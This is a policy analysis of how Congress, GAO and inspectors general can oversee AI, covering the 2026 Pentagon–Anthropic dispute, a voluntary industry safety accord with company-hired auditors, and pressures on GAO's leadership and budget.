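Some government decisions are made and reversed before an audit could begin. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company switched off both models for every customer in response. The department lifted the order 18 days later, on June 30. Some analysts thought the order was meant to prevent the Chinese government from gaining access to Mythos, while others complained that the process behind the reversal was opaque.

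Slow audits are less of a problem when the subject changes slowly. An audit of one model's accuracy could be out of date on the day GAO published it, but an audit of whether the Pentagon retests a model after each update would still be useful after the vendor had replaced the model three times. Audits of contract terms, staffing and how offices report accidents would also stay useful.

When events move quickly, Congress has other tools. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) described the June order in a report by the end of July and updated the report in October. Committee staff can also ask GAO for a briefing during an audit. Both are less reliable than a finished audit, because CRS relies mainly on public sources and GAO's findings may change as it gathers more evidence.

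### What nuclear power and intelligence suggest

Members of Congress can oversee nuclear power without understanding how a reactor works. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which began work in 1975, keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant and can order a plant to shut down. Congressional committees and GAO oversee the commission.

The arrangement has failed at times. In 2001 the commission's staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection, but let the owner run it for several more weeks. In March 2002, workers found that acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Nobody was hurt. GAO reported in 2004 that the commission should have caught the corrosion, and that its inspections had produced inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant.

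Secrecy makes intelligence agencies hard for legislatures to oversee. After investigations in the 1970s exposed spying on Americans, the Senate and then the House set up permanent intelligence committees whose members can see secret material. Congress was still poorly informed about the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects, which began in 2002. Senate staff had to review more than six million pages of records, and their summary, released in December 2014, found that the CIA had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information.

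In both cases the overseers relied too much on what the organization they oversaw told them, but they eventually found out what had happened. Whether that delay would be acceptable with advanced AI depends on how much harm the AI could do in the meantime. A legislature that takes 12 years to reconstruct what happened can still punish officials and change the law, but it can't undo a disaster.

Nuclear power is also easier to oversee than AI in some ways. Reactors stay in one place, their designs change slowly and engineers understand the physics, whereas a company can copy an AI model to thousands of machines or change it overnight. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a regulator could count those developers far more easily than the Pentagon can count its own uses of AI.

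The United States has no equivalent of the nuclear commission for AI, and no official has an inspector's power to enter AI companies. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to new models for security checks up to 30 days before release, according to MeriTalk.

### Who can look inside an AI company

Congress's auditors can require answers from the Pentagon but mostly not from private AI companies. Neither GAO nor the DoD inspector general has a general right to examine how a company trains and tests its models.

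On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

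| | GAO | DoD inspector general | Auditor hired under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the subject | Mostly committees of Congress | Mostly the inspector general | The company and the auditor, within the accord's terms |
| Who pays | Congress | Congress, through the department's budget | The company |
| Access to a company's records | Only where a law or agreement provides it | Subpoena, for work on Pentagon programs | Whatever the contract allows |
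| Who gets the findings | Congress and usually the public | The Secretary, Congress and usually the public | The company first; others depending on the terms |

The hired auditors could see much more than GAO. A company that wants a credible endorsement has a reason to share its test results, training records and unreleased models. Access before release matters because a model may be in use for some time before the public sees it. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April 2026, two months before it released a comparable model to everyone. Private audit firms can also pay AI experts more than the government can.

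The weakness is that the company chooses and pays its own auditor. Corporate accounting works this way too, and in 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts. Andersen had earned $52 million from Enron the year before, about half of it for work other than auditing. In 2002 Congress responded by tightening the rules for private auditors rather than having GAO audit every company. It created a board to inspect the audit firms, restricted the other services they could sell to their clients and gave independent directors the job of hiring the auditor.

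Congress could treat AI auditors the same way. It would then need only enough experts to check a few audit firms, not every model. But accountants work from detailed common rules, and AI has nothing comparable yet. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If that goes ahead, the companies could help write the standards as well as hire the auditors who check whether they meet them.

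Privately written standards can still work. A private board writes American accounting standards, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, oversees it and can enforce them. The AI accord has no such backing because it is voluntary, so a company that misses a date breaks no law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House has been considering whether to make the commitments binding.

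GAO may also be able to get information about a company's model indirectly. If a federal agency tests the model before release, the results become agency records, which GAO can normally demand, though exceptions for intelligence records could block it. The Pentagon could also use its contracts to require access for auditors, as GAO has advised since 2021. But its bargaining power is limited, because its 2025 contracts with AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, while Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026. A company might give up the contract to avoid a condition it disliked.

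### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over what the military could do with a commercial AI model, and Congress had passed no law that settled the question.

Anthropic has said that in June 2024 it became the first company to put frontier models, the most advanced kind, on classified government networks. By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Congressional Research Service analysts wrote that Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policies but insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. News reports said the military had used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked how the Pentagon was using Claude, and officials worried that the company might try to restrict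 them.

On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and said military contractors could not do business with it.

The department relied on two separate laws, so the case went to two courts:

- **California.** A federal district judge temporarily blocked one designation in March and struck it down for good on August 27. The judge found that the department had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, as well as the law on how agencies make decisions. The ruling also stopped Hegseth's order to other contractors.
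- **Washington.** On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation made under the other law. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Anthropic's products from its own systems unless a court steps in again.

The government argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the military uses AI, because they, not vendors, answer for military operations. In its view, a commander who depends on a model can't stop mid-operation to ask whether the vendor approves. If each company wrote its own exceptions, the military would have to track different rules for every product.

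Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians, and that mass surveillance of Americans violates their fundamental rights. It also objected to being labeled a security risk when the government could have bought from another company instead. Trade groups warned that the designation would discourage innovation, and former defense officials were among those who wrote to Congress to oppose it.

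The two exceptions have different justifications. Reliability is partly a technical question, and the maker of a model has evidence about it that the buyer may lack. Aircraft manufacturers similarly set limits on how customers may fly their planes. Surveillance is a question of law and rights. An AI company has no special authority on that question, but it can still refuse to take part.

Whether "all lawful purposes" is a reasonable term depends largely on whether the law already forbids everything that would be dangerous. The main American policy on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the department can rewrite or waive without a vote in Congress.

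Neither ruling, as the Congressional Research Service describes them, decided when a model is reliable enough to put in a weapon. In April the service noted that Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on their reliability. Three senators have introduced bills on military AI, which MeriTalk summarized:

- Elissa Slotkin's would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to authorize a nuclear launch, to carry out lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorization or to conduct mass surveillance.
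- Adam Schiff's would require a designated human commander to keep final authority over any use of force involving autonomous or semi-autonomous AI weapons.
- Kirsten Gillibrand's would restrict AI in domestic surveillance, nuclear deployment and fully autonomous weapons.

Congress could learn about this dispute without an inventory or an audit, because both sides argued it in public, but its members did not agree on a rule. Better information might therefore not be enough to produce oversight, which makes the outlook for overseeing advanced AI worse in one respect than the audits alone suggest.

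Congress's response can be read more charitably. A few months is not long to write a law on a new subject, and the Congressional Research Service listed waiting for the courts as one option. The committee drafts of the next defense bill do address autonomous weapons. Lawmakers also still lack some facts, because the department has not publicly set out all the ways it uses these models.

### The condition of the auditors

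The argument based on the Pentagon's example also assumes that Congress's auditors will stay as strong as they were when they did this work, which is now in doubt.

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Defense Department. By law, a president must give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons before removing an inspector general. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. The Pentagon office has kept publishing critical work, including its May 2026 reports on Advana's data and on the neglect of the civilian harm program. It is much harder to tell whether an office has become more cautious about which subjects it picks.

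GAO has had no permanent head since December 2025, when Gene Dodaro's 15-year term ended and Orice Williams Brown became acting comptroller general. On November 16, 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, which has fought GAO over findings that the administration illegally withheld money. The budget office's director, Russell Vought, calls GAO "hyper partisan", according to Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*.

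The law provides for a commission of ten lawmakers to recommend at least three candidates to the president. A Democratic senator complained that the commission never met. A Senate committee nevertheless approved Ueland by 8 votes to 7 on December 1, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* (2026). The full Senate may vote before the end of the year, though Republican Senator Thom Tillis is insisting on a separate vote for Ueland rather than a vote on a group of nominees (Heckman, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*, 2026).

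In an open letter, 540 former GAO employees warned that if one party sees the agency's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss". Ueland told senators "I'm not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*). The committee's chairman, Rand Paul, said both parties agree that GAO is objective, and blamed Congress for not acting on its recommendations. The record of GAO's AI recommendations to the Pentagon lends some support to his complaint.

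A new comptroller general could not easily drop GAO's AI audits. Brown told the House that at least 95 percent of GAO's resources go to work that Congress has requested or required. The comptroller general decides whether to sue an agency for records, but GAO has seldom sued. It sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 over records of an energy task force, lost in the trial court and did not appeal. The larger risk is to GAO's credibility, because its reports are effective only if both parties believe them. The new comptroller general could serve until about 2041.

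GAO is also shrinking. Congress has kept its appropriation at $811.9 million since fiscal 2024 while costs have risen. Even if GAO gets the $860 million it requested for fiscal 2027, it expects to employ about 10 percent fewer people than at the end of fiscal 2024. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would give it $611.9 million and bar it from suing over withheld funds, Roll Call reported. Even with the about $50 million GAO expects from other sources, this is less than the $736.5 million it budgeted for staff in fiscal 2026. The cut may not happen. In 2025 House appropriators backed a cut of nearly half, but the Senate's version kept funding level (Roll Call's *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts* (2025)).

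Auditing AI takes skills that GAO is still building. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, is mainly about the agency's own use of AI. It rates that work "foundational" or "developing" in all five areas it covers, with data and infrastructure in the lower category. GAO brought back the post of chief technology officer in June and is preparing courses that should also teach staff how to audit other agencies' AI. Unlike the Pentagon, GAO publishes an inventory of its AI uses, though it has far fewer to list.

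AI tools could help a smaller staff get through documents faster. They would help less with other causes of delay, such as the long wait before GAO and the Pentagon began a public version of the Navy review.

Congress once had its own office for this kind of question, the Office of Technology Assessment, which answered to a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. In 1988 it studied the software for President Reagan's planned missile shield, which nobody could test in a real war. It found a significant chance that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was needed. This gave lawmakers a usable judgment years before they had to decide whether to deploy the system.

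Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting Congress's own spending. The office cost about $22 million a year, or a little under $50 million in today's money, which is roughly a thousandth of the $46 billion the Pentagon wants for AI computing. GAO has taken over part of the office's work with a science and technology team it set up in 2019, and in 2025 it published an assessment of generative AI and the policy options for dealing with it.

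Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment would give Congress more technical staff and a bipartisan board. But the office's critics complained in 1995 that its studies arrived too late to influence votes, and the most advanced AI models change much faster than the missile defenses it studied.
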